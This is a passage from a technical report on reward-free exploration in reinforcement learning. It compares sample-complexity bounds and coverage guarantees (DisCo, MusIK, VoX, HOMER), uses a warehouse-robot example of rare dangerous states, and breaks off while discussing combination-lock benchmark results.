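- Adding up the H steps gives a total error of at most H · H · Sδ = H²Sδ.

The threshold δ = ε/(2SH²) makes this ε/2. In the warehouse with ε = 0.5, the rare states can therefore distort the value of any policy by at most 0.25, out of a possible 4. The other half of ε allows for sampling error in the significant states.

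The value of the planner's chosen policy is then within 3ε of the best policy's value. The three ε terms come from the error in valuing the best policy, the error in valuing the chosen policy, and imperfect optimisation. Any planner with a small optimisation error will work, and the same data can be used for any number of reward functions.

The argument is sound, but the same δ allows a policy to pass through insignificant states in up to HSδ = ε/(2H) of its episodes, which is one in 16 for these numbers. This guarantee is fine if an episode can lose at most 4 points, but useless if one of those states causes a loss too large to ignore.

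### The price of not knowing the reward

The agent has to record about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε², so the dependence on S, A and ε can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. An agent that knows its single reward function in advance needs only about SAH²/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Not knowing the reward therefore adds a factor of S to the number of episodes needed.

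The proof starts from an environment with one decision. Each action sends the agent to one of 2n end states with almost equal probabilities, all within a fraction ε of 1/(2n). The actions hardly differ for any single end state, but if a reward chosen later is 1 in exactly the end states that one action slightly favours, the small differences add up to order ε. To be ready for every such reward, the agent has to learn all 2n probabilities for every action, which takes about nA/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues then place n copies of this decision at the ends of a branching corridor, which multiplies the number of episodes by n. Letting the end states give reward over many steps adds the factor H².

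Every state in this environment is easy to find. With 128 end states, an agent sees all of them in about 700 episodes on average. The S²A/ε² comes from estimating probabilities accurately. Finding rare states is a separate requirement, and the number of episodes it takes grows as 1/δ. A safety check requires both finding the dangerous states and estimating how likely each policy is to end up in them.

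### Bounding everything missed at once

Many missed states, each reached with probability below δ, can add up to a large probability, so a bound on their total probability would be more useful. Several algorithms provide such a bound that holds for every policy.

Jin and colleagues analyse the simplest method, a variant of the older RMAX algorithm, for comparison. It treats a state as known once the robot has tried every action there a fixed number of times, and it rewards the robot for reaching unknown states. The robot can reach unknown states only a limited number of times before they become known too. Eventually even the policy that looks best for leaving the known states rarely leaves them, so no policy leaves them often. Their analysis puts the amount of exploration needed at H¹¹S²A/ε³ or more, which they call quite poor.

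Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, give a graded version of this bound. They work with linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a known vector of d numbers, and the probability of each next state is a linear function of that vector. Pairs with similar vectors have similar transition probabilities, so the agent can learn about states it has never visited. An ordinary MDP is the special case with one dimension for each pair, d = SA.

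Their procedure, CoverTraj, handles one step h at a time and runs m rounds. In each round, it rewards a learner for visiting directions (vectors) that the data so far cover poorly. It then sets aside the directions that the data now cover well enough as that round's group, and roughly doubles the number of episodes for the next round. With high probability, the output satisfies two conditions:

- No policy visits group i with probability above 2⁻ⁱ⁺¹.
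- No policy visits the directions left over after round m with probability above 2⁻ᵐ.

These bounds follow from the learner's low regret. The reward for a direction shrinks as data accumulate, so the learner can collect only a limited total from it. If some policy could still visit the remaining directions often, the learner would have collected much less reward than that policy, which the regret guarantee rules out.

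In the warehouse's last layer, the foot of the ramp can only be in group 1 or 2, because a policy reaches it half the time. After nine rounds, the leftover bound is about 0.002, so the edge may still be in the leftovers. After ten rounds, the bound is 0.00098, just below the edge's reach probability of 0.001, so the edge must be in one of the groups and the robot must have data on it. Each further round halves the leftover bound and roughly doubles the number of episodes, so the number of episodes again grows roughly as 1/δ.

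The user also sets how much data each group needs. When the goal is reward, Wagenmaker and colleagues require a quarter as much data per direction in each group as in the one before, because errors about places that policies rarely visit affect reward less. Someone preparing a safety check would probably want more data on those places, which would require more exploration.

In a linear MDP, though, exploration can cover a feature direction well without visiting every state that shares it. If the foot of the ramp and the edge have the same feature vectors, visits to the foot count as data on both. This doesn't harm predictions of what comes next if the linear model is right, but the robot may never have gone over the edge.

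Ridel and Cohen bound the total in ordinary MDPs with far fewer episodes than Jin and colleagues' separate runs. They run one learner with a reward of 1/(c + visits) for each combination of state, action and step, where c is a constant, so the robot keeps seeking the combinations it has visited least. The exploration policy is the average of the policies the learner tried. They call a combination poorly covered if the exploration policy visits it with probability at most ω. After about S²AH⁴/ε episodes and with a suitable ω, no policy averages more than about ε/H total visits per episode to the poorly covered combinations.

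By the formula, bringing that total down to about 0.001 in the warehouse takes 12.8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Another advantage of their definition for a certificate is that the robot can measure how often its exploration policy visits a state by running that policy. Whether a state is δ-significant depends instead on the best of all policies, which nobody can observe.

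### Exploring without a fixed episode length

A robot with a horizon of 4 never finds a state 50 moves away. In 2012, Lim and Auer proposed autonomous exploration, a version of the problem without fixed episodes. The robot can act for any number of steps and can reset to the dock. It has to find the states it can reach within L steps on average, learn a policy for reaching each one, and decide when to stop.

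*Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) calls a state L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average. In our warehouse, the top of the ramp takes 5 steps to reach, since half the attempts end at the packing table and need a reset. The foot of the ramp takes 6 and the edge about 3,500. With L = 10, the robot should find nine states.

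Their algorithm, DisCo, keeps one set of states that it can reliably reach, at first just the dock, and another of states that it has seen but can't yet reach reliably. It repeats the following round:

1. Go to every state in the reliable set and try every action there until there are enough samples. Put any new states in the other set.
2. Among the states in the other set, keep as candidates those that some action in the reliable set leads to with an estimated probability of at least (1 − ε/2)/L. If there are none, stop.
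3. For each candidate, make an optimistic estimate of how many steps it takes to get there through the reliable set. If even the lowest estimate is above L, stop. Otherwise move that candidate into the reliable set and start again.

The stopping rule works because of the limit L. If every action in the reliable set led to some state with probability below 1/L, getting there through that set would take more than L steps on average. So if a state is next to be added to the reliable set, some action from a state the robot can already reach must lead to it with probability at least 1/L. For L = 10, the robot has less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of missing the new state if it tries that action 100 times. The earlier impossibility argument relied on a state with an arbitrarily small transition probability. DisCo doesn't rule out such states, but its completeness claim doesn't cover them.

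DisCo may therefore stop after it has seen the dangerous state. If the robot turns right 1,000 times at the top of the ramp, it has an 86% chance of going over the edge at least once. The estimated probability of going over on a single turn will be around 0.002, which is too low for the edge to become a candidate when L = 10. DisCo then returns its nine states and leaves the edge in the set of states it has seen but not returned. Anyone using DisCo for a safety check should keep that set.

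A worse problem is that DisCo can miss states that are easy to reach. For example, if a conveyor drops the robot in one of 1,000 bays at random and every bay leads to the same trapdoor, the robot always reaches the trapdoor in two steps. But reaching any particular bay takes about 2,000 steps on average, so with L = 50 no bay becomes a candidate. DisCo stops with only the dock in its reliable set and has never seen the trapdoor, although μ(s) = 1 for the trapdoor in any episode long enough to get there.

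This is why DisCo's guarantee covers only incrementally controllable states, which the robot can reach within L steps on average while passing only through other such states and resetting everywhere else. Lim and Auer showed that finding all L-controllable states can take a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of those states. I expect the fixed-horizon guarantee to be the safer of the two for a warehouse with conveyors, because it depends only on μ(s).

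Lim and Auer also allowed infinitely many states. Tarbouriech and colleagues report a technical problem in that part of the analysis, which Lim and Auer acknowledged. The problem disappears if the number of states is finite, so DisCo assumes a known upper bound on that number. The bound can be extremely loose because the sample complexity grows only with its logarithm, which is about 230 for a bound of 10¹⁰⁰. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023) nevertheless calls this dependence highly undesirable, since the state space is unknown and may be unbounded.

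Researchers working with large environments mostly give up the guarantee that every reachable state has been found. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) note that exact algorithms for covering all reachable states don't scale to deep reinforcement learning. Their method picks the robot's next target by multiplying an estimate of how reachable a state is by a novelty score that falls with the number of visits, so an unreachable target should score zero however novel it is. The method outperformed earlier ones on their benchmarks, including mazes with unreachable states and one-way moves. But it draws its targets from states already in its memory and learns reachability with a neural network, so high coverage on a benchmark doesn't bound how much it misses elsewhere.

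### The best bounds now

For arbitrary rewards, the number of episodes needed is known up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm by Ménard and colleagues (2021) needs about S²AH³/ε² episodes, and Ridel and Cohen proved a matching lower bound for environments whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. They extended the branching-corridor construction by letting the agent wait before it decides, so it must learn a new list of probabilities for every step. If the probabilities stay the same at every step, H² replaces H³. According to Ridel and Cohen, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) achieves this rate, which matches the lower bound of Jin and colleagues.

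The robot needs less exploration if it has to prepare for only a limited number of rewards. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed the extra factor of S for this case, but only when ε is tiny, because its bound has a large second term. Ridel and Cohen shrank that term, and Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, eliminated it for M rewards that the robot knows before exploring.

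| Rewards to prepare for | Source | Episodes, without constants and logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε | Ten-state warehouse, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 656 million |
| Any | Ménard and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | 51,000 |
| Limited class, revealed later | *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* | SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 1.3 billion |
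| Limited class, revealed later | Ridel and Cohen | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 108,000 |
| M = 20, known in advance | Chen and Zhang | SAH³ log M/ε² | 15,000 |

The last column is useful only for comparing formulas. Chen and Zhang's theorem, for instance, includes a logarithm raised to the fourth power, which is about 7,000 for these numbers at 95% confidence.

Their result suits a safety check with a fixed list of accidents, where each accident is represented by a reward of 1 for causing it. Doubling the length of the list adds little, because the amount of exploration needed grows with log M. But accident probabilities require a much smaller ε than 0.5, and at ε = 0.001 the 15,000 in the table becomes 3.8 billion. The check also covers only accidents that somebody thought to list.

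For autonomous exploration, DisCo needs about L⁵SΓA/ε² steps, where S is the number of states that are incrementally controllable within L + ε steps and Γ is the largest number of those states that a single action can lead to. *Layered State Discovery* lowers this to LSΓA/ε², but measures ε as a fraction of L. On that scale, DisCo's L⁵ becomes L³, so the improvement is a factor of L². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) proved the first lower bound for the problem and gave an algorithm that nearly matches it when the number of L-controllable states grows polynomially with L.

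## MusIK: covering hidden states without a minimum reachability assumption

When states are hidden, an algorithm has no list of states to aim for. PCID (Du and colleagues) and HOMER (Misra and colleagues) therefore work one layer at a time. They collect images from the next layer using policies that cover the earlier ones, learn to tell the new layer's states apart, and then learn to reach them. Both proofs need a lower bound on η_min. MusIK (Multi-step Inverse Kinematics) also works layer by layer, but Mhammedi and colleagues proved a guarantee for it without such a bound. Before their proof, nobody knew whether an algorithm of this kind could succeed without one.

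### How missed states hide other states

A robot must pass through one layer to study the next. If it never finds the top of the ramp, it can't find the foot of the ramp or the edge.

An algorithm that ignores hard-to-reach states can also miss states that are easy to reach. In the conveyor example, 1,000 random bays all lead to the same trapdoor. Each bay has μ(s) = 0.001, so an algorithm that ignores states with μ(s) below 0.01 ignores every bay. It then has no way to learn about the trapdoor, even though the trapdoor has μ(s) = 1.

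Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, explain how such losses compound. If the covers for the first layers fall short of the best possible reaching probabilities by up to ε, the best bound one can hope to prove on the next cover's shortfall is Cε, where C is greater than 1. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. With C = 2, a bound of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten more layers and no longer guarantees anything.

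A lower bound on η_min keeps the error from growing across layers. If every state has μ(s) of at least 0.001 and the shortfall is at most 0.0005, the cover reaches every state with at least half the maximum possible probability. The next layer can start from that factor of one half, and no error carries over. Without the bound, this argument fails, which Golowich and colleagues call a common obstacle for layer-by-layer exploration. They add that the algorithm often still works and only the proof has to change.

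### Predicting an earlier action from a later image

To build the cover for layer h, MusIK starts at layer h − 1 and works back to the dock. At each layer t on the way, it does the following:

1. Draw a policy from the finished cover for layer t, run it up to that layer and record the image.
2. Take a random action.
3. Draw one of the S partial policies already built for the layers after t, follow it to layer h and record the image there. (When t = h − 1, the robot is already there after step 2.)
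4. After n such episodes, train a model to predict, from the two images, which action the robot took in step 2 and which partial policy it drew in step 3.
5. For each label that the decoder can give to the final image, build a new partial policy. In layer t, it takes the action, and then follows the continuation, that the model rates most probable for that label.

Once t reaches 1, the partial policies start at the dock, and these S policies form the cover for layer h.

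Guessing a past action helps the robot reach a future state because of Bayes' rule. The robot chose its action at random, so the probability of each action, given where the robot started and ended, is proportional to the probability that the action leads from that start to that end. From the side aisle, left always leads to the packing table, and right leads there half the time. If the robot ended at the packing table, it turned left with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. If it ended at the top of the ramp, it must have turned right. In both cases, the more probable action is the better one for getting there.

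The best possible prediction depends only on the two latent states, since lighting and clutter carry no further information about the action. A decoder followed by a table can therefore represent this prediction. The table has a row for each of the S² pairs of states, and each row has AS entries, one for each combination of action and partial policy, for a total of AS³ entries, or 2,000 for the ten-state warehouse.

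MusIK predicts the partial policy as well as the action because its decoders may number the same states differently. It trains a new decoder at every backward step, so the top of the ramp may be state 3 in one and state 7 in the next. If the algorithm joined an action for "state 3" to a continuation for "state 3", it might join policies with different destinations. Predicting which continuation the robot followed lets the model match continuations by where they led.

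The policies depend on history because the continuation depends on an image the robot saw earlier. A general history-dependent policy would need a table that grows exponentially with H, but MusIK's policies need only the trained models for each layer, so they take little memory to store and little compute to run.

The example from Misra and colleagues showed that predicting an action from the images just before and after it can merge states that an explorer must separate. Lamb and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting from images further apart in time fixes this when data are unlimited. Mhammedi and colleagues were the first to combine such predictions with systematic exploration and prove a result for finite data.

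### Policies that stop at rare states

The proof keeps errors from compounding by comparing MusIK's policies with an artificial class of policies. It adds a terminal state to every layer and an extra action, "stop", that sends the robot to the terminal state for the rest of the episode. It then fixes a cut-off τ and goes through the layers in order, marking a state as rare if no policy still in the class reaches it with probability τ or more. Every policy in the class must then stop on entering that state. Mhammedi and colleagues call the result the truncated policy class. The real robot never stops in this way, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which states are rare.

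Truncation has little effect on reachability. Each rare state in a layer is reached with probability below τ, so stopping at all of them lowers the probability of reaching any later state by at most τ times the number of states in that layer. Summing over layers gives a total loss of at most Sτ.

In return, rare states drop out of the error. Suppose MusIK is learning to reach some target in layer h, and compare its policy with the best truncated policy for that target:

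- At a state that isn't rare, the earlier covers supply enough data, so the learned action is almost as good as the best one.
- At a rare state, the learned action may be a blind guess. But the truncated policy stops there and has no chance of reaching the target, so the learned policy can't do worse.

With enough episodes, the remaining error is at most τ/(2H) per layer, or τ/2 in total. If the best truncated policy reaches a target with probability at least τ, this error is at most half of that probability, so the new cover reaches the target at least half as often as that policy does. The earlier covers have the same guarantee, so the factor of one half doesn't get worse from one layer to the next.

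The loss Sτ enters only once, at the end. Mhammedi and colleagues set τ = ε/(2S), which makes the loss ε/2. If μ(s) is at least ε, the best truncated policy still reaches s with probability at least μ(s) − ε/2, which is at least μ(s)/2. MusIK's cover reaches s with at least half that probability, or μ(s)/4.

This also deals with the conveyor. The dock, the bays and the trapdoor make at least 1,002 states, so for ε = 0.01 the cut-off τ is below 0.000005. Each bay has a probability of 0.001, so none counts as rare. Excluding all the rare states lowers the probability of reaching any later state by at most ε/2, so it can't cause a state with μ(s) of ε or more to be missed.

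Sometimes the algorithm has to change as well as the proof. Golowich and colleagues truncate the environment instead of the policies, and their algorithm runs a planner while it builds each cover. The planner's loss in reaching probability can be proportional to the cut-off, but the next step of the proof needs errors smaller than the cut-off, so they run the exploration in phases. If the planner fails, some policy the algorithm already has must be visiting the supposedly rare states with non-trivial probability. The algorithm adds such policies to its data collection and starts again. Each failure uncovers new states, so the number of phases is limited. The algorithm returns the covers from all phases, without working out which one succeeded.

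### The number of episodes

The theorem for MusIK is that, with high probability, it returns a (1/4, ε)-policy cover for every layer after about

A²S¹⁰H⁴(AS³ + log|Φ|)/ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms of the other quantities. Φ is the set of candidate decoders, and |Φ| is their number. The term AS³ comes from the table and log|Φ| from the choice of decoder. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, log|Φ| is only 230.

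For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 6 × 10²² episodes, which would take 2 billion years at a million episodes per second. This environment is trivial, because S counts the states in all layers together. Ten states over ten layers leave one state per layer, so every policy reaches every state. With ten states in each layer, S is 100 and the formula gives about 6 × 10³⁵ episodes.

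Mhammedi and colleagues call the dependence on S, A and H loose and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can improve it. The bound only shows how many episodes are sufficient, and MusIK has solved a test environment with 300 latent states in a feasible number of episodes, far fewer than the formula would require. This gap is a serious problem for a coverage certificate, because someone who stops after a feasible number of episodes may well have good policies, but the theorem no longer shows that they cover every state above the threshold.

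### What the threshold replaces

MusIK's user chooses ε instead of having to supply a valid lower bound on η_min, as HOMER's user must, and the guarantee holds however rare the rarest state is. It holds in both the nine-state and the ten-state warehouse because it covers only states with μ(s) of at least ε, leaving those below ε uncertified.

Suppose MusIK has returned a (1/4, 0.01)-policy cover for an environment with S = 10. For any state with μ(s) of at least 0.01, one of the ten policies for its layer reaches it with probability at least 0.0025. A robot that picks one of the ten at random therefore reaches it with probability at least 0.00025. About 21,000 more episodes per layer are enough for 95% confidence that the data contain images of every such state.

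Ten missed states with μ(s) just under 0.01 could together appear in almost one episode in ten. Reducing that to one in 1,000 requires lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001, which multiplies the number of episodes by 10,000.

MusIK sometimes covers states that are too rare for its theorem's guarantee. In the ten-state warehouse with ε = 0.01, the cut-off τ is 0.0005. The edge has μ(s) = 0.001, which is below ε but above τ, so neither it nor any other state counts as rare in the proof. If the robot runs the full number of episodes, its cover reaches the edge at least half as often as possible. But relying on this requires already knowing that μ(s) is at least 0.0005 for every state in the warehouse, which is again a lower bound on η_min.

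MusIK still makes two assumptions about what the robot hasn't seen. The true decoder has to be among the candidates, and the user has to know S or an upper bound on it, because S sets both the number of labels and the number of episodes. If the user believes the ten-state warehouse has nine states and supplies decoders with nine labels, the true decoder is missing and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem doesn't rule out merged states either. Each policy aims at some latent state, but the algorithm can't tell which one.

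### Why the cost grows with 1/ε²

When the robot can see its states, finding policies for all states with μ(s) above δ takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/δ. For MusIK, the number is proportional to 1/ε². Making the threshold ten times smaller therefore requires ten times as many episodes when the states are visible and 100 times as many for MusIK.

Hidden states alone don't explain this. Mhammedi and colleagues also analyse a version of MusIK for states the robot can see, and its bound has the same 1/ε² factor. The table compares the formulas for the ten-state warehouse and a threshold of 0.001.

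| Algorithm | States | Episodes, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MusIK | hidden | 2 × 10²² |
| MusIK, simplified version | observed | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Jin and colleagues, one learner per state and step | observed | 2 × 10⁹ |

Having to decode the states accounts for a factor of 10,000 here. The remaining factor of a billion is the gap between two methods that are both given the states. Faster growth in 1/ε accounts for a factor of 1,000 in that gap, and higher powers of S account for most of the rest.

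The growth rates differ because the two proofs measure error differently. MusIK's proof bounds a trained model's error by roughly 1/√n after n episodes, whether the event is common or rare. EULER, the learner that Jin and colleagues use, has an error bound that is smaller for rare events, which gives the 1/δ rate.

Mhammedi and colleagues describe 1/ε² as the optimal rate both for finding a near-optimal policy and for finding a policy cover with a fixed α, citing lower bounds for observed states. This is right for near-optimal policies but seems too strong for covers, since the method of Jin and colleagues produces a (1/2, δ)-policy cover at a faster rate. The cited lower bounds therefore don't show that hidden states require 1/ε² when the goal is only to reach every state above a reachability threshold.

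### Optimistic algorithms

Another family of algorithms avoids η_min through optimism, which means acting as if anything still uncertain might yield a high reward. If the robot can see its states, it can do this by adding a bonus for the ones it has rarely visited. It can't count visits to hidden states, so each algorithm in this family uses a different workaround.

OLIVE searches over every way of valuing the robot's options that fits the data and follows the most optimistic one. It uses few episodes, but nobody knows how to do this search efficiently in general. Rep-UCB adds bonuses based on an estimated decoder. To learn a good enough decoder, it also needs a set Ψ of candidate models of the environment that includes the true one. BRIEE needs only candidate decoders, but it trains its decoder against an adversary, which raises the number of episodes it needs to order 1/ε⁴.

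| Algorithm | Episodes for a policy within ε of the best | S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A²S³H³ log\|Φ\|/ε² | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Rep-UCB | A²S⁴H⁵ log(\|Φ\|\|Ψ\|)/ε² | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| BRIEE | A¹⁴S⁸H⁹ log\|Φ\|/ε⁴ | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| MusIK, followed by a planner | 4A²S¹²H⁸(AS³ + log\|Φ\|)/ε² | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The last column assumes 10¹⁰⁰ candidate decoders and as many candidate models. In their comparison, Mhammedi and colleagues list the number of samples MusIK needs for a cover with threshold ε. But finding a policy within ε of the best requires a cover with threshold ε/(2SH²). For the values used here, the smaller threshold multiplies the number of samples by 4 million, and the table in this report includes that factor.

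These formulas apply to a single reward that the robot observes while it explores, so they suit a check for one accident that someone has named in advance and can recognise. They are less useful for finding unknown states. BRIEE, for instance, doesn't build a policy cover.

OLIVE's bound on the data needed for a single reward contains no η_min, so the minimum reachability assumption was never necessary for data efficiency in that case. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022) came to the same conclusion for reward-free exploration with RFOLIVE, a reward-free version of OLIVE. The difficulty is computation. The data these methods need grow with log|Φ|, but the early ones had to go through the candidate decoders one by one, which is impossible when there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

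### When the states cannot be listed

Some environments have no short list of latent states, such as a robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously. Low-rank MDPs are a common model for these environments. They are like the linear MDPs of Wagenmaker and colleagues, except that the robot has to learn the d-number vectors that describe the state-action pairs. A Block MDP is the special case with d = SA.

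*Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) presents VoX, an algorithm that explores such environments without a reachability assumption. VoX searches for a small set of policies whose average vectors can be combined, with weights of limited size, to give the average vector of any other policy. Data from these policies then cover all the directions that any policy can visit. VoX needs about d¹³A²H⁶(d + log|Φ|)/ε² episodes. The first version of the paper required reachability, and a later revision removed that requirement.

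Their definition of a policy cover uses a different threshold. In a low-rank MDP, each possible next state also has a vector, which determines how likely every state-action pair is to lead to it. The cover has to include a state if some policy reaches it with probability at least ε times the length of that vector. In the warehouse, only a right turn at the top of the ramp leads to the edge, with probability 0.002, so the edge's vector has length 0.002. The best policy reaches the edge with probability 0.001, half that length. The cover therefore has to include the edge for any ε up to 0.5, whereas MusIK's definition doesn't require it at ε = 0.01.

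The impossibility argument still holds, because a set of policies can cover a state that has never been discovered. For example, the set covers the edge if one of its policies often turns right at the top of the ramp, even if the robot has never gone over. MusIK's guarantee also has to exclude some states, which the paper notes is necessary without an assumption like reachability.

Coverability is a more general measure of how hard an environment is to cover. It is the smallest number C for which a single distribution over a layer's states gives every state at least 1/C of its maximum reaching probability, μ(s). With finitely many states, C is the sum of μ(s) over the layer. The last layer of the warehouse has C = 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.001 = 2.501. The 1,000 bays behind the conveyor have C = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, because no policy can favour one bay over another. C can be small even when there are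 infinitely many states. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) develops exploration methods for environments with low coverability, which include low-rank MDPs.

A small C makes it possible to collect data useful for every policy, but it doesn't make rare states easy to observe. The edge adds only 0.001 to C, and an accident with μ(s) = 10⁻⁶ would add even less.

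### What an explorer must be able to compute

MusIK is efficient only if somebody can solve its training problem, which is to predict an action from two images. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster work out which prediction problems reward-free exploration requires. They compare two:

- **One-context regression:** predict a number from one image, when the right answer depends only on the image's latent state.
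- **Two-context regression:** predict a number from two images, when the right answer depends only on their two latent states.

They show that two-context regression is enough to explore any Block MDP. Their algorithm, PCE, is a modified HOMER that no longer needs η_min. Like the algorithm of Golowich and colleagues, it repeats the whole exploration and keeps policies from earlier rounds as a backup. It runs SH rounds, or 40 in the ten-state warehouse. PCE's cover has an additive error of ε, so it guarantees nothing for states with μ(s) of ε or less. The number of episodes is polynomial, but the theorem doesn't specify the exponent.

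They also prove the converse, that anyone with a working explorer can use it to solve two-context regression. Suppose each example has two images and an answer y that is 0 or 1. We can turn these examples into a two-step environment. The explorer receives the first image and picks an action a between 0 and 1, which we treat as its prediction of y. It then receives the second image with probability 1 − (a − y)², and otherwise a fixed image that means failure. To reach a given latent state as often as possible, a policy has to predict y well whenever the second image comes from that state. A policy cover contains such a policy for every latent state, and one-context regression can then learn to choose among these policies' predictions based on the second image. The proof needs the mild condition that two of the latent states are always directly visible.

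It follows that if two-context regression is infeasible for some set of decoders, then so is any general method for exploring Block MDPs with those decoders, no matter how easy it is to collect episodes.

One-context regression is easier, but under a standard cryptographic assumption it isn't enough for ordinary episodes. Rohatgi and Foster show that it is enough if the explorer can return to any situation it has already seen. The explorer can then save a list of earlier images, continue from them many times and learn to predict, from a new image alone, which one it came from. A simulator can usually restore a saved situation, but a robot in a real warehouse can't.

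For low-rank MDPs, the corresponding form of one-context regression is not enough, even with such resets. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about lattice problems. It uses environments in which every layer has a hidden correct action and the images look like noise to any efficient algorithm. A feasible number of episodes contains enough information to identify the correct actions, but if the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do so, and an explorer can miss states that the correct actions would reach easily.

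## The combination lock: testing coverage where every state is known

The theorems for hidden states require more episodes than anyone could run, so they don't show what the algorithms achieve with a realistic number. Researchers test this in environments they have built themselves, where they can compare what an algorithm found with the full list of latent states. Misra and colleagues built one such environment, the diabolical combination lock, to test HOMER. It was later used to test BRIEE and MusIK too.

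### Two good states and one bad state

The main version has 100 steps and ten actions. The agent starts in one of two good states, with equal probability. Every later step has two good states and a bad one, which makes 299 latent states in all. Each good state has one right action, which the designers draw at random before learning starts. The right action leads to one of the next step's two good states, with equal probability. The other nine actions lead to the bad state, and the agent then stays in bad states until the episode ends.

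Taking the right action in a good state at the last step earns a reward of 1. A wrong action in a good state earns 0.1 half the time. This small reward is misleading because the agent can collect it immediately but then has no chance of the large one.

The agent observes only 128 numbers that encode the state and the step, with random noise added and a fixed rotation applied, so no single number reveals the state. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that the lock is not quite a Block MDP, because the noise can make two states produce the same observation.

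### Easy to reach on purpose, almost impossible by chance

An agent that always takes the right action stays in the good states, and chance decides which one it is in, so it reaches each with probability 1/2. An agent can reach any bad state with certainty by making a mistake earlier. So μ(s) is 1/2 for good states and 1 for bad states, and η_min is 1/2.

Random play has to guess right at every step.

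| Step | Best policy's chance of reaching a given good state | Random play's chance of being in either good state | Expected number of such visits in 10 million random episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 10⁻¹ | 1 million |
| 5 | 1/2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 28 | 1/2 | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | 1/2 | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 10⁻⁹² |

Earning the final reward takes one more right guess, so random play earns it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In 10 million episodes, random play has about a 99% chance of never reaching any good state at step 10 or later. Those good states make up 182 of the 299 states, and a policy that always takes the right actions reaches each of them in half its episodes.

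Memorising a sequence of actions doesn't work either, because the agent has to recognise which of a step's two good states it is in. The right actions for the two states differ at 90 of the 100 steps on average, and at those steps a fixed sequence can match only one of them. With 90 such steps, the best fixed sequence succeeds with probability 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷.

### HOMER against standard learners

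Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with five other methods: A2C, PPO, the same two algorithms with a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND), and PCID. A2C and PPO are popular reinforcement learning algorithms that explore mainly by keeping their actions somewhat random. RND trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights, and rewards the agent for observations where the prediction is poor, since those are probably new. Each method had at most 10 million episodes to learn a policy that achieved at least half the best possible reward.

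A2C and PPO failed on every lock longer than three steps because they learned to collect the misleading reward. With the novelty bonus, both solved locks of up to 25 steps but failed at 50 and 100. PCID failed at every length. HOMER solved every lock tested, up to 100 steps.

Maps of the states that the algorithms visited, based on 100,000 episodes sampled from the whole run, show one baseline failing to explore from step 5 onward and another from step 28, while HOMER explores all 100 steps. The second baseline is presumably PPO with the bonus, the best of the novelty methods. The bonus helped it a lot, since random play would have needed about 10²⁷ episodes to get that far (see the table above), but this baseline still missed most of the good states.

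A blank spot on such a map doesn't prove that the algorithm never visited the state. For a run of 10 million episodes, the map uses one in 100 of them, so a state visited 50 times has about a 60% chance of not appearing.

### Why PCID failed although every state was easy to reach

PCID's guarantee requires a lower bound on η_min, and the lock's value of 1/2 is high. PCID failed because the lock violates another of its assumptions, that any two states in the same layer differ in how the agent gets to them.

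PCID groups observations by the earlier state and action that probably led to them. In the lock, the two good states at each step follow the same earlier states and actions in the same proportions, so PCID can't separate them. Its policies choose one action per group, so they take the same action in both good states. When the two states need different actions, that action is wrong half the time, so the policy does no better than a memorised sequence of actions.

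HOMER's policies choose actions directly from observations, so one policy can act differently in the two good states even if HOMER gives them the same label while exploring.

Someone certifying coverage might verify the reachability bound, because it sounds like the demanding assumption, and overlook the other assumptions. In the lock, they would be right about η_min, but their algorithm would still miss most of the good states.

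### The merged states in HOMER's model

After exploring the 100-step lock, Misra and colleagues used HOMER's learned labels to reconstruct the states and transitions. At step 8, HOMER had given both good states the same label. This was correct because the two states happened to share the same right action, which made them kinematically inseparable, so no data could distinguish them. With ten actions, this happens at about one step in ten. A perfect explorer would therefore report only about 289 latent states in an environment built to have 299.

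HOMER also made one real mistake in 100 steps, when it merged two states that can be distinguished. This didn't affect its reward, because HOMER doesn't plan with the reconstructed model. Misra and colleagues say that avoiding such planning helps keep these errors from cascading.

A safety check relies on the model, so one merged state could make its result wrong. In the lock, the designers could find the mistake by comparing HOMER's labels with the true states. Someone who didn't know the true states could not have detected the merge from the reward, because the learner still earned close to the full amount.

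### BRIEE and MusIK on the same lock

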